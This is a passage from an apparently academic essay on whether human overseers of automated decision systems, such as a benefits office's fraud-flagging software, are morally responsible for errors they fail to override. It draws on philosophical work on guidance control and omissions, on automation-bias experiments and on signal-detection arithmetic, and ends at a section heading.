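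She isn't responsible for the suspension, but the explanation depends on which account of control is right. Her careful reading responds to many reasons, so it may count as moderately responsive on Fischer and Ravizza's original account. If so, she had guidance control, and only her ignorance excuses her. On Todd and Tognazzini's amended account, she lacked guidance control because she couldn't have recognised what was wrong with the flag. On either account, she has done nothing blameworthy, even though she had a working button.

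The last caseworker has a working button and a screen that would have shown her the mistake, but two years ago she decided to stop opening files so that she could leave early. She now lets flags through out of habit, and because she never opens a file, nothing in it can affect the habit. She therefore has no guidance control of today's omission. Yet it would be strange if she could escape responsibility by making herself unable to notice mistakes.

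Philosophers usually trace responsibility in such cases back to an earlier choice. A driver may be too drunk to react to a pedestrian, but he is responsible for hitting her if he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, tentatively suggests conditions for such cases. The agent must be responsible for earlier actions that led, without excusing interference, to her present state of mind. She must still have the power to form the intention she lacks, and must have been able to carry it out. Clarke adds that she should probably also have foreseen the sort of thing that might result, or reasonably been expected to foresee it.

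The caseworker seems to meet these conditions. Two years ago she was deliberating well, she knew that the system made mistakes, and she could have gone back to reading files at any time. So she is responsible for the suspension because of what she decided then.

Small changes to the case make the verdict less secure. If the system checked only for missing signatures when she stopped reading, and the office added wage-matching later, she may not have been able to foresee a wrong flag of this kind. If she instead read a little less each month until she was reading nothing, there is no single choice to trace her responsibility back to.

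Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, notes that philosophers still dispute whether a satisfactory account of tracing is possible. He also doubts that responsibility for small earlier failings always amounts to responsibility for a serious omission. In his example, a parent who fails to feed a child may have eaten the last of the food on Sunday, or failed on Monday morning to decide to feed the child, but it isn't clear that responsibility for such things amounts to responsibility for manslaughter. The same doubt applies to a caseworker who was slightly careless on many mornings.

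### The overseer in Black's seat

In Frankfurt's story, Jones acts while Black watches, ready to intervene. Philosophers have mostly asked whether Jones is responsible. In human oversight, the machine is in Jones's position and the overseer is in Black's, and the question is whether the overseer is responsible.

Frankfurt himself gave a reason to think that someone who only watches can be in control. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, quotes his 1978 example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. Frankfurt thinks the driver is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and could do so more or less effectively. This idea concerns whether someone is acting at all, so it differs slightly from what Fischer means by guidance control. Di Nucci suggests that by Frankfurt's standard,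 Black takes part in what Jones does even when Black leaves Jones alone.

An overseer who never intervenes may still be exercising control, as long as she would intervene if there were reason to, as a driving instructor watching the road would.

In his 1986 paper, Fischer explained regulative control with an example even closer to human oversight. A computer is flying a plane while the pilot monitors it. The computer turns the plane west, and the pilot lets it. According to Fischer, the pilot has regulative control over the turn if he could have made the plane go west despite a fault or a gust of wind, and could also have overridden the autopilot and sent the plane elsewhere. This early use of the term is broader than the strict one because the pilot isn't guiding the plane at the time. Even so, a sleeping pilot couldn't exercise either power.

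The caseworker has at most half of this pilot's power to intervene. She can release a payment that the system is about to stop, but she never sees a fraudulent claim that the system fails to flag.

The overseer also differs from Black, whom Frankfurt calls "an excellent judge of such things". Because Black judges so well, he does nothing only when Jones is doing what he wants. If a caseworker monitored a system that well, every suspension that went through would in effect have her approval, and it would be reasonable to hold her responsible for it. When a real overseer does nothing, she may have checked the flag and agreed with it, or she may have missed the mistake, and the office's records would look the same in both cases.

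The other difference is that Jones is a responsible agent, so someone is responsible for shooting Smith whatever we decide about Black. A fraud-scoring system doesn't regard itself as a fair target of resentment, so it can't meet the ownership condition, and resenting it would achieve nothing. If the caseworker overseeing it isn't responsible for a wrong suspension either, then no one present is. This may be part of why people are so ready to hold the overseer responsible, but the lack of another candidate doesn't give her control that she didn't have. The people who bought the system or designed her screen may also be responsible, even though they weren't there.

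Di Nucci uses the coasting driver mainly to argue that Frankfurt's views conflict. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones would no longer be guiding what his body did, so the shooting wouldn't be his action. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, since Black is the killer in the only other scenario. If Di Nucci is right, Frankfurt hasn't refuted the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, and an overseer may need an alternative in order to be responsible. Override power would then matter more, but it would still be only a necessary condition for responsibility.

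### Whether omissions require the power to act

Many philosophers who agree with Frankfurt about Jones think that omissions are different. Fischer's 1986 paper gives an argument for this. To be responsible for doing something, or for failing to do it, a person needs some kind of control over it. A lifeguard who rescues a child controls the rescue by bringing it about, even if he couldn't have done otherwise. A lifeguard who fails to rescue a child doesn't bring a rescue about, so the only control he can have over a rescue is the power to bring one about. He is therefore responsible for the failure only if he could have rescued the child.

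If this is right, an overseer whose override button doesn't work is never responsible for the output she fails to stop. That gives some support to the argument from the button, because it makes override power necessary for responsibility. However, Fischer argued only that responsibility for an omission requires at least this much control, not that this much control is enough.

Fischer changed his mind after Frankfurt altered the Sharks case. In Frankfurt's version, which Fischer quotes, there are no sharks. If John had even begun to consider saving the child, an irresistible desire to do something else would have overwhelmed him. He never considers it and walks on out of indifference. John couldn't have saved the child, yet he seems responsible for not doing so. By 1997 Fischer held that neither actions nor omissions require the ability to do otherwise, but that both require guidance control.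 The two-stage account fits this case well. The desire played no part in John's walking on, so we set it aside when we assess his mechanism, and the child would have lived if he had dived in.

Clarke accepts these verdicts about John but thinks the two-stage account goes wrong elsewhere. In one of his cases, your head itches and you decide not to scratch it, unaware that steel bars around your arm would have stopped you. Clarke thinks you clearly aren't responsible for not scratching. But this is a simple bodily omission, so only your mechanism counts, and it is fine. Fischer and Ravizza's account therefore seems to imply that you are responsible.

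Another disputed case has a close parallel in offices. The sharks are in a pen, and a man who wants the child to drown would release them if John jumped in to save the child. Fischer and Ravizza think John is responsible here. When they ask whether the outcome was sensitive to what he did, they ignore any event that didn't happen but would have started a new chain of causes leading to the same outcome. The man never opened the gate, so they suppose it stays shut. Clarke disagrees, pointing out that John wouldn't be responsible if an excited shark would have broken the gate. He can't see why it should matter that a man would have opened it instead.

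The case changes if a supervisor would have reversed the caseworker's override within the hour, and the caseworker, not knowing this, lets a flag stand that she can see is wrong. Fischer and Ravizza's rule seems to make her responsible for the suspension, because the supervisor never intervened. Clarke's view implies that she isn't, because nothing she could have done with the button would have kept the payment going. Clarke seems to be right. This matters in practice because caseworkers in an office where supervisors routinely undo overrides have a working button but usually can't use it to keep a payment going.

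Instead of requiring sensitivity to bodily movement, Clarke proposes that someone is responsible for omitting an act only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. He makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability. If you released sharks into the bay yesterday so that nobody could rescue a drowning child, you can't use the sharks as an excuse for not rescuing the child today. Similarly, a caseworker who unplugged her own override button couldn't use that as an excuse for not overriding a decision.

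Clarke gives ability a central role but doesn't treat it as enough either. When someone decides not to act, he also requires that she be responsible for that decision and have the power to intend the act. He allows that knowledge may be required too. Without some such requirement, his view couldn't explain why the careful caseworker whose screen hides the error is blameless, since she would have been able to override the flag if she had intended to.

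Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that it is hard to accept both Frankfurt's verdict about Jones and the usual verdict about Sharks. He arranges four cases in a series, starting with the free sharks and then the sharks in the pen. In the third, an observer would give John an irresistible urge to walk on if he seriously considered a rescue. In the fourth, John saves the child, but a kinder observer would have made him do so if he had considered walking on.

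In every case, whatever removes John's alternative plays no part in what actually happens. Swenson finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could affect responsibility. So if John isn't responsible for letting the child drown in Sharks, he isn't responsible for saving the child in the last case, which has the same structure as Frankfurt's story about Jones. Swenson trusts the verdict about Sharks more than the verdict that Jones is responsible, because Sharks is more realistic and because his confidence about Jones weakens when he considers the philosopher David Widerker's question of what Jones should have done instead.

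Cyr accepts the series but reasons through it in the opposite direction. He is sure that Jones is responsible, so he concludes that John is responsible for not saving the child even in Sharks. Nearly everyone who has written about the case disagrees, but Cyr cites Florian Cova's finding that people's intuitions about it are quite mixed.

Cyr also tries to explain why the usual verdict is so attractive. If robbers are holding John at gunpoint in a bank, he isn't responsible for failing to press an emergency button close to his hand, and the guns are the reason he doesn't press it. Cyr thinks we are so used to cases like this that we also excuse John in Sharks, although the sharks had nothing to do with his walking away. It would be disingenuous for John to tell the child's parents later that the sharks would have stopped him.

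But the excuse may sound so bad for another reason: John deserves just as much blame as he would have if there had been no sharks, as Fischer's distinction implies, even though he isn't responsible for the death. Swenson has since given this reply. Cyr rejects it but leaves his reasons for future work, and until he gives them, the usual verdict about Sharks seems safe enough.

On Cyr's view, then, responsibility doesn't even require override power. He reports that Fischer changed his view again in 2017 and now thinks that responsibility requires this power for complex omissions, such as failing to save a child, but not for simple bodily ones. Letting a payment stop would be a complex omission. The debate continues. *The puzzle(s) of Frankfurt-style omission cases* (2017) argues that the right solution to the puzzle about ability raises other, more intricate puzzles.

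The dispute also affects whether it matters if an office uses a gate or a switch. Swenson observes that by voting for one candidate, Jones refrains from voting for the other. He thinks that Jones must be responsible for both or for neither, as long as he knows that doing one means doing the other and he has the same abilities with respect to each. The same reasoning applies to the caseworker whose faulty buttons both register as "accept", if she works at a gate. If responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise for omissions but not for actions, she is responsible for accepting the flag but not for failing to override it. That is hard to believe, because she did both with one click. This counts against treating actions and omissions differently, though perhaps not decisively.

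Nobody in this debate holds that the ability to act is sufficient for responsibility. An asymmetry between actions and omissions could at most show that laws must give overseers the power to override outputs if overseers are to be responsible for the ones they let through.

### Rare overrides and careless overseers

Someone might object that nearly every overseer will pass the first stage, because the standard for reactivity is low. A caseworker who overrides one flag in a thousand seems to meet it, and even one who has never overridden a flag may have a mechanism that would respond to a strong enough reason.

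The objection is partly right. A low override rate doesn't prove that an overseer lacks guidance control. Nearly all the flags may be correct, or she may see the errors and not care, in which case she is responsible for each one she lets through. But her one override may have come from a different mechanism from the one she usually uses. If she opened that file because she recognized the claimant's name, the override came from reading, and it doesn't show that her usual habit of not reading responds to reasons.

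Receptivity is also harder to achieve than reactivity, and the number of the overseer's overrides is poor evidence of receptivity. Researchers can learn more by measuring whether she overrides wrong flags more often than right ones.

Fischer contrasts moderate responsiveness with a strong form, in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Claimants need caseworkers who come close to the strong form when they review flags. But responsibility requires only the moderate form, which sets a low standard for reactivity, so a caseworker could be responsible for every wrong flag she sees and still release none of the payments.

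Negligence is a harder problem for the five-step argument. People often hold others responsible for things that never crossed their minds. A father who forgets that his child is in the car hasn't decided to leave the child there, and the mechanism that produced his action may not have been responding to reasons when he locked the door. If he can be to blame, perhaps an inattentive caseworker can be too, even if we can't point to a choice she made two years ago.

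Intuitions conflict here. Frankfurt (2008), in *Inadvertence and Moral Responsibility*, describes the intuition that we aren't morally responsible for unintended consequences of what we do. But Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, separate unwitting omissions, which involve a failure of rational agency, from things that simply never come to mind, such as phoning whoever comes first in the Munich telephone directory today, an example they borrow from Joseph Raz. A caseworker who forgets to open a file when checking files is her job has failed in some way, unlike someone who doesn't make that call.

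Clarke considers whether responsibility for such failures can be direct. He imagines forgetting to buy milk on the way home, and suggests that he may be directly responsible for not buying it if nothing suspicious made him forget, he still had the power to intend to buy it, and he would have been able to buy it if he had intended to. He doesn't insist on this, since many philosophers think that all responsibility for forgetting must trace back to earlier actions. If it can be direct, then guidance control at the time isn't always necessary for responsibility, and the second step of the argument is too strong.

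The conclusion would still hold, however. If a caseworker is negligent, it's because checking the file was her job, she could have checked it, and doing so would have revealed the mistake. A working button doesn't establish any of this. The caseworker whose screen hides the error has the same button and has neglected nothing. It would also be unfair to call someone negligent for skipping a check she had no time to make.

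### Reducing risk without making anyone responsible

A defender of Article 14 could reply that this is irrelevant, because the article is meant to reduce risk and its drafters may never have intended it to make overseers morally responsible. On that view, the law should be judged by whether fewer claimants lose money because of wrong flags.

This reading of the text seems correct, and either aim, reducing risk or making an overseer responsible, can be met without the other. An office could delay every large suspension for a week and text the claimant in the meantime, which might prevent a good deal of harm without giving any overseer guidance control. A caseworker who sees plain errors and ignores them is fully responsible but does not reduce risk.

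But the reply doesn't help a law that secures only override power. Suppose again that 5 flags in 100 are wrong. A caseworker who overrides five of every hundred flags at random will release, on average, 0.25 wrongly stopped payments and 4.75 rightly stopped ones. To do much good without releasing too many rightly stopped payments, she has to be more likely to override a flag when it is wrong, so she needs some way of telling which flags are wrong. A law that aims only to reduce risk therefore depends on her noticing errors just as much as a law that aims to make her responsible.

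The reply also makes it harder to hold overseers to account under Article 14. If the article is only about risk, an office's compliance with it is no evidence that the caseworker was responsible for a particular suspension. An employer who wanted to blame her would have to find out what she saw, what she could have seen, and whether she had earlier chosen not to look.

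## Whether overseers notice that the machine is wrong

A caseworker can't override a flag for being wrong unless something first makes her doubt it. The reason an overseer most needs to be receptive to, in Fischer's sense, is that the output is mistaken. Psychologists can test this receptivity fairly directly by mixing wrong outputs with right ones and checking whether people treat them differently.

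### From output to suspicion

Before the caseworker can suspect that the system has merged two people's records, she has to give the flag some attention. She also needs evidence independent of the system's conclusion, such as the employer's address in the wage record, and has to compare it with what she knows about the claimant, who has never lived in that city. She then has to take the mismatch as a sign that the flag may be wrong, though she could also take it as a sign that the claimant is hiding a second home.

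*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring similarly. Cues to an error must be available, and the overseer must detect and correctly interpret them before she has any reason to intervene. The order matters to an office that wants to improve its oversight, because training might help the caseworker interpret an odd address, but it can't help her spot an error in the claimant's wages if the screen shows only the total.

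Some errors can't be detected from any single case. If the system wrongly flags migrants' claims twice as often as other people's, each flag may look reasonable, and only someone who looks at hundreds of them will see the pattern. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of monitoring to people who review aggregate data over days or weeks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that an overseer needs a standard of what is fair before they can detect unfairness, which makes it harder to detect than a factual mistake.

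Automation bias can stop the caseworker at any step. She may not open the file at all, or she may see the odd address and assume that the system has information she lacks. Psychologists call following a machine's wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert an error of omission. Suppose the software usually warns caseworkers when two records might belong to different people, but this time no warning appears, so the caseworker doesn't check. That is an error of omission. The labels depend on whether the machine gave bad advice or no alert, so they don't settle whether letting the payment stop is an act or an omission in the philosophers' sense.

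Bad advice from people may do as much harm as bad advice from machines, although the name "automation bias" suggests a special weakness for machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had written all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

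### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer and colleagues propose studying overseers with signal detection theory, which deals with judgments made from imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. In human oversight, the signal is an error in the output. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she overrides.

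In this model, every output gives the overseer some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but some right outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. She overrides an output when the evidence passes her threshold. Her sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average for wrong outputs and the average for right ones:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative values. The formula assumes that the evidence from right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves with the same spread.

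Suppose a caseworker overrides 30% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones. Her d' is z(0.30) minus z(0.05), or about −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. She misses most of the errors, but she is still six times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one.

If H equals F, d' is zero. For example, a caseworker who overrides 20% of wrong flags and 20% of right ones isn't responding to error, though she may be responding to something else, such as how poor the claimant seems.

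A low hit rate can also come from a high threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the usual measure of the threshold, c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]. For the caseworker with the 30% hit rate, c is about 1.08, which is cautious. If she kept the same sensitivity but lowered c to zero, she would override about 71% of wrong flags and 29% of right ones. She may have had doubts about many of the flags she let through but judged them too slight to act on.

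For this reason, overrides are an imperfect test of whether overseers notice errors. A caseworker who sees errors but never acts on them and one who never opens a file will both leave the machine's decisions unchanged. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask what they suspected or watch what they looked at.

Benk and Miller found that advice can move the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, so a "hit" meant finding a real theme rather than catching an AI error. Participants who saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those without AI help, but overall accuracy was about the same. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold. A fraud flag might likewise reduce the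 evidence that even an experienced caseworker needs to believe there was fraud.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in cases about invented patients. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. The AI recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases, and participants learned after each decision whether it was correct. They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones, which gives a d' of about 0.98 for the group.

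The figure is a little uncertain because the analysis counted 50 unrecorded responses, about a tenth of the total, as rejections. Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation, and they rated wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. Some of their doubt seems to have lowered their ratings without changing their decisions, and Choudhury and colleagues observe that lower trust in incorrect advice doesn't necessarily mean that people will reject it.

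Physicians did better in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs in up to six difficult cases, with AI advice in all but one. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have given an optimal choice 31.8% of the time.

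These physicians chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from the recommendation, much less often than unaided physicians did when the advice was good, and tended to do so more often when it was poor. The difference between these two effects was statistically clear. Seven participants in the whole study, five of them in this group, wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", which reverses the usual roles in human oversight.

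This is good evidence that experts can improve on bad advice, but it is less encouraging for the benefits office. Unaided physicians chose optimally 47.1% of the time, so much of the improvement over the AI came from knowledge they already had, and the gain from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance. The physicians also moved towards the AI's exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. They benefited from being able to adjust the recommendation, but a caseworker who can only click "accept" or "override" cannot choose something close to it.

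Sivaraman and colleagues also tried advice meant to leave physicians more freedom. One group saw two or three options to consider, and another saw options to avoid. Neither group did better than unaided physicians, and the group shown options to avoid did significantly worse than the group given a single recommendation. Some physicians found conflicting options confusing. Giving an overseer more to think about can evidently distract her from the case.

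People can also agree with a wrong output without having relied on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but in some the doctor couldn't see them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 39% of consultations where it was hidden, compared with about 56% where it was visible.

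The difference between these two figures was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the system. Still, the doctors behind the 39% figure never saw the AI's advice, so they can't have been deferring to it. The cases misled them in the same way they misled the AI.

A randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the readers gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. The unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of the 93, so only the other 12 changed from correct to incorrect with AI help.

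All 93 matches are missed errors for the patient, but they differ in what they show about responsibility. In 12 of them, the person had reached the right diagnosis without the AI and so clearly had the knowledge to doubt its output. In the other 81, the person would have made the same mistake alone and may have had no way of recognising it. Training that person to be wary of machines would do little good, because she needs a better grasp of pathology or more evidence.

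People may not use contrary evidence even when it is available. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians 60 invented patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians saw each result immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards judged the drug more effective for the first group.

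The labels helped produce the evidence that seemed to confirm them. Physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would be expected to recover, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who compared only total recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The benefits office could make a similar mistake if it investigates only flagged claims, because it will then find fraud only among those claims.

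The second experiment, with 118 physicians, rules out this excuse. The drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still preferred to treat the "highly sensitive" patients, and they rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for that group and 47 for the other, on a scale where the correct answer was zero. Vinas and colleagues allow that deferring to the AI might have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease. That is a fair defence of the physicians' early decisions, but a weaker one of those they made after seeing dozens of results.

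Several studies report much lower rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI output led medical experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%.

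These percentages are shares of all decisions, including those where the advice was right, so they aren't rates of missed errors. People who follow wrong advice in 9% of trials miss nine errors in ten if the advice is wrong in a tenth of trials, but fewer than one in five if it is wrong in half. The studies do show that people sometimes trust machines too little, which matters because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but no sensitivity to whether the advice is right.

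An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found far more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly.

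Taken together, the studies suggest that overseers can notice some of the machine's errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate, but that in some studies they agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice.

Real overseers may do worse than the participants in these experiments. The AI was wrong in over half of the cases that Choudhury and colleagues used, but in only 2.3% of the assisted readings in the lung trial. People who see an error in every second case have more reason to keep looking than people who rarely see one. Long periods of watching may also raise the threshold for reporting an error. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) compared the first and last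 four minutes of an online vigilance task. By the end, people were more reluctant to report a signal and had more lapses of attention. There was no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity.

### Explanations as an aid to detection

Giving overseers an explanation of the system's output, so that they can see where its reasoning went wrong, has had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which they increased it. It also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm.

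Explanations can even make people less demanding. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the estimated drop in the threshold was largest in the group that received explanations and indications of uncertainty with the recommendations.

One likely reason is that an explanation often draws on the same faulty information as the output. If the benefits system's explanation cites "undeclared wages of €1,400 a month", it is only repeating the merged record. This makes the flag more convincing but gives the caseworker nothing independent to compare it with. Showing her the two underlying records, with the mismatched fields marked, would be more useful.

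Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a design closer to this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that showed which part of the image to check and what signs to look for, but gave no verdict. When the advice was wrong, these participants looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often than the others did, and spent longer on the image.

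The eye movements suggest that an interface can help with attention and comparison, where many failures to notice errors begin. They don't establish that the card improved diagnoses, because a reader can look at the right place and still miss the error. The card's designers also knew what a reader should check, and a provider can't write such a card for a kind of mistake it hasn't foreseen.

### Being aware of automation bias

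Article 14(4)(b) instead requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute's three experiments test how much awareness helps. Participants classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with advice from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Anyone who looked at the cells could see the errors.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and others nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages gave the same information, but emphasising errors reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions more than emphasising accuracy did. Although the Act permits either wording, a provider who takes point (b) seriously should therefore tell caseworkers that one flag in twenty is wrong, rather than that the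 system is 95% accurate.

In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. Participants who received it picked up less of the AI's bias and repeated it less in later samples that they judged alone. This carry-over is a serious problem for oversight, because an overseer who has absorbed the system's mistakes has lost her own standard for judging it. In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but participants with AI advice still made more errors than people who worked without it.

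Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the physicians with error-free advice. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

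The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by the errors. Even so, the trained physicians clearly didn't catch every planted error.

Point (b) is therefore worth having, but awareness is not enough, because a caseworker who knows that she tends to trust the system too much still doesn't know which flags are wrong. She can check more files, which might raise her sensitivity if the files contain the evidence and she has time to read them. Or she can override more flags, which lowers her threshold and raises her false-alarm rate along with her hit rate. Vicente and Matute's participants could check the evidence because the cells were in front of them, but a caseworker who sees only a total for the claimant's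 wages can do little except override more flags.

Tests of overseers for automation bias, such as those envisaged in the draft European standard on human oversight, therefore need to include correct outputs as well as planted errors, and to record how many of each the official rejects. Counting only the planted errors caught gives H alone, and an official who rejected everything would score 100%.

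### From a group's hit rate to one caseworker

Suppose such a test gives the benefits office a hit rate of 30%. The caseworker's own chance of noticing the merged records could still be higher or lower than that. Perhaps three in ten caseworkers read every file and catch every error, while the rest skim and catch none. Then we need to know whether she was one of the readers. Or perhaps all the caseworkers catch every outdated address, which accounts for 30% of the errors, and nobody ever catches a merged record. In that case, it hardly matters how carefully she read the file.

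A hit rate is evidence about a type of mechanism, such as skimming flags on this screen at this pace. Fischer's test of responsibility concerns the mechanism that actually led one person to accept one flag. If nearly everyone who skims misses merged records, that person probably couldn't have noticed this one by skimming, but she may have been reading rather than skimming. Even a hit rate of zero shows only that nobody noticed, not that nobody could have. The overseers may all have had the evidence on their screens and habitually ignored it.

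To judge her fairly, an office could start by checking whether she opened the file, how long she had it open and whether she had caught similar mistakes before. It could then give ten of her colleagues the same flag, mixed in with others, under the same conditions. If nine spotted the second employer, she could hardly say the mistake was invisible, though she might still have been too ill that morning to see it. If none did, the office would need some special reason to think she could have spotted it.

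## Whether overrides correct errors or add them

A caseworker who overrides many flags isn't necessarily a better overseer than one who overrides none, because most of the flags she overrides may be correct. Her overrides are also acts, so they don't raise the puzzles about omissions. If she releases a fraudulent payment that the system had rightly flagged, she has caused the loss herself.

Fischer requires the reasons that a mechanism recognises to form an understandable pattern. For an overseer to correct a machine, that pattern must relate to the machine's errors. Suppose one caseworker releases more payments when she is in a good mood, and another releases more to claimants with local-sounding surnames. Both override the system often, but neither a good mood nor a surname has any bearing on whether the system has merged two people's records, so these overrides don't track its errors.

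The second caseworker may still be responsible. If she favours some surnames out of prejudice and is capable of seeing what is wrong with that, she is guiding her clicks badly, and we would blame her. The first caseworker may not know that her mood affects her, which makes her harder to blame. Neither gives much protection to claimants who were wrongly flagged.

### When overriding lowers the number of errors

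Even overrides that do track error can make things worse. Let p be the error rate, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Out of N outputs, pN are wrong, and an overseer with hit rate H corrects pHN of them. The remaining (1 − p)N are right, and with a false-alarm rate of F she overturns (1 − p)FN of those. If the decision is yes or no, each right output she overturns becomes a new error. Overriding therefore lowers the total number of errors only if

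pH > (1 − p)F

In other words, more than half of her overrides must be of wrong outputs.

Take the caseworker who overrides 30% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones, and suppose that 5% of flags are wrong. This is what happens on average to 1,000 flags:

| | She overrides | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong flags | 15 errors corrected | 35 errors left in place |
| 950 right flags | 47.5 errors added | 902.5 right decisions |

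Her overrides raise the number of errors from 50 to 82.5. She is six times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one, but there are 19 times as many right flags.

With the same hit rate, she would have to keep her false-alarm rate below about 1.6% to reduce errors. With both rates unchanged, she would reduce errors if the system were wrong more than one time in seven. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment improved on an AI that was wrong in over half of its cases, but with the same hit and false-alarm rates they would add more errors than they corrected if the AI were wrong less than about a quarter of the time. Whether an overseer reduces errors therefore depends partly on how often the system is wrong.

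She could be more selective. On the bell-curve model of her judgments, the best threshold for someone with her sensitivity would have her override fewer than two flags in a thousand. She would correct about one error and add about 0.7, so she would no longer do net harm, but she would do almost no good either. The exact numbers depend on the far ends of the curves, so they are only rough. In particular, the model leaves out glaring errors, such as a claimant with a recorded age of 190. A caseworker who overrode only flags like that could help a good deal without any unusual skill.

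The condition also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Many people would think it worse to stop an honest claimant's rent money than to let a fraudulent payment continue. If it is k times as bad, a caseworker's overrides do good overall when kpH > (1 − p)F. For the caseworker in the table, this means that overriding is better than accepting every flag only if k is above about 3.2. If k is above about 26, the office would do better still to release every flagged payment.

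### Outcomes that nobody sees

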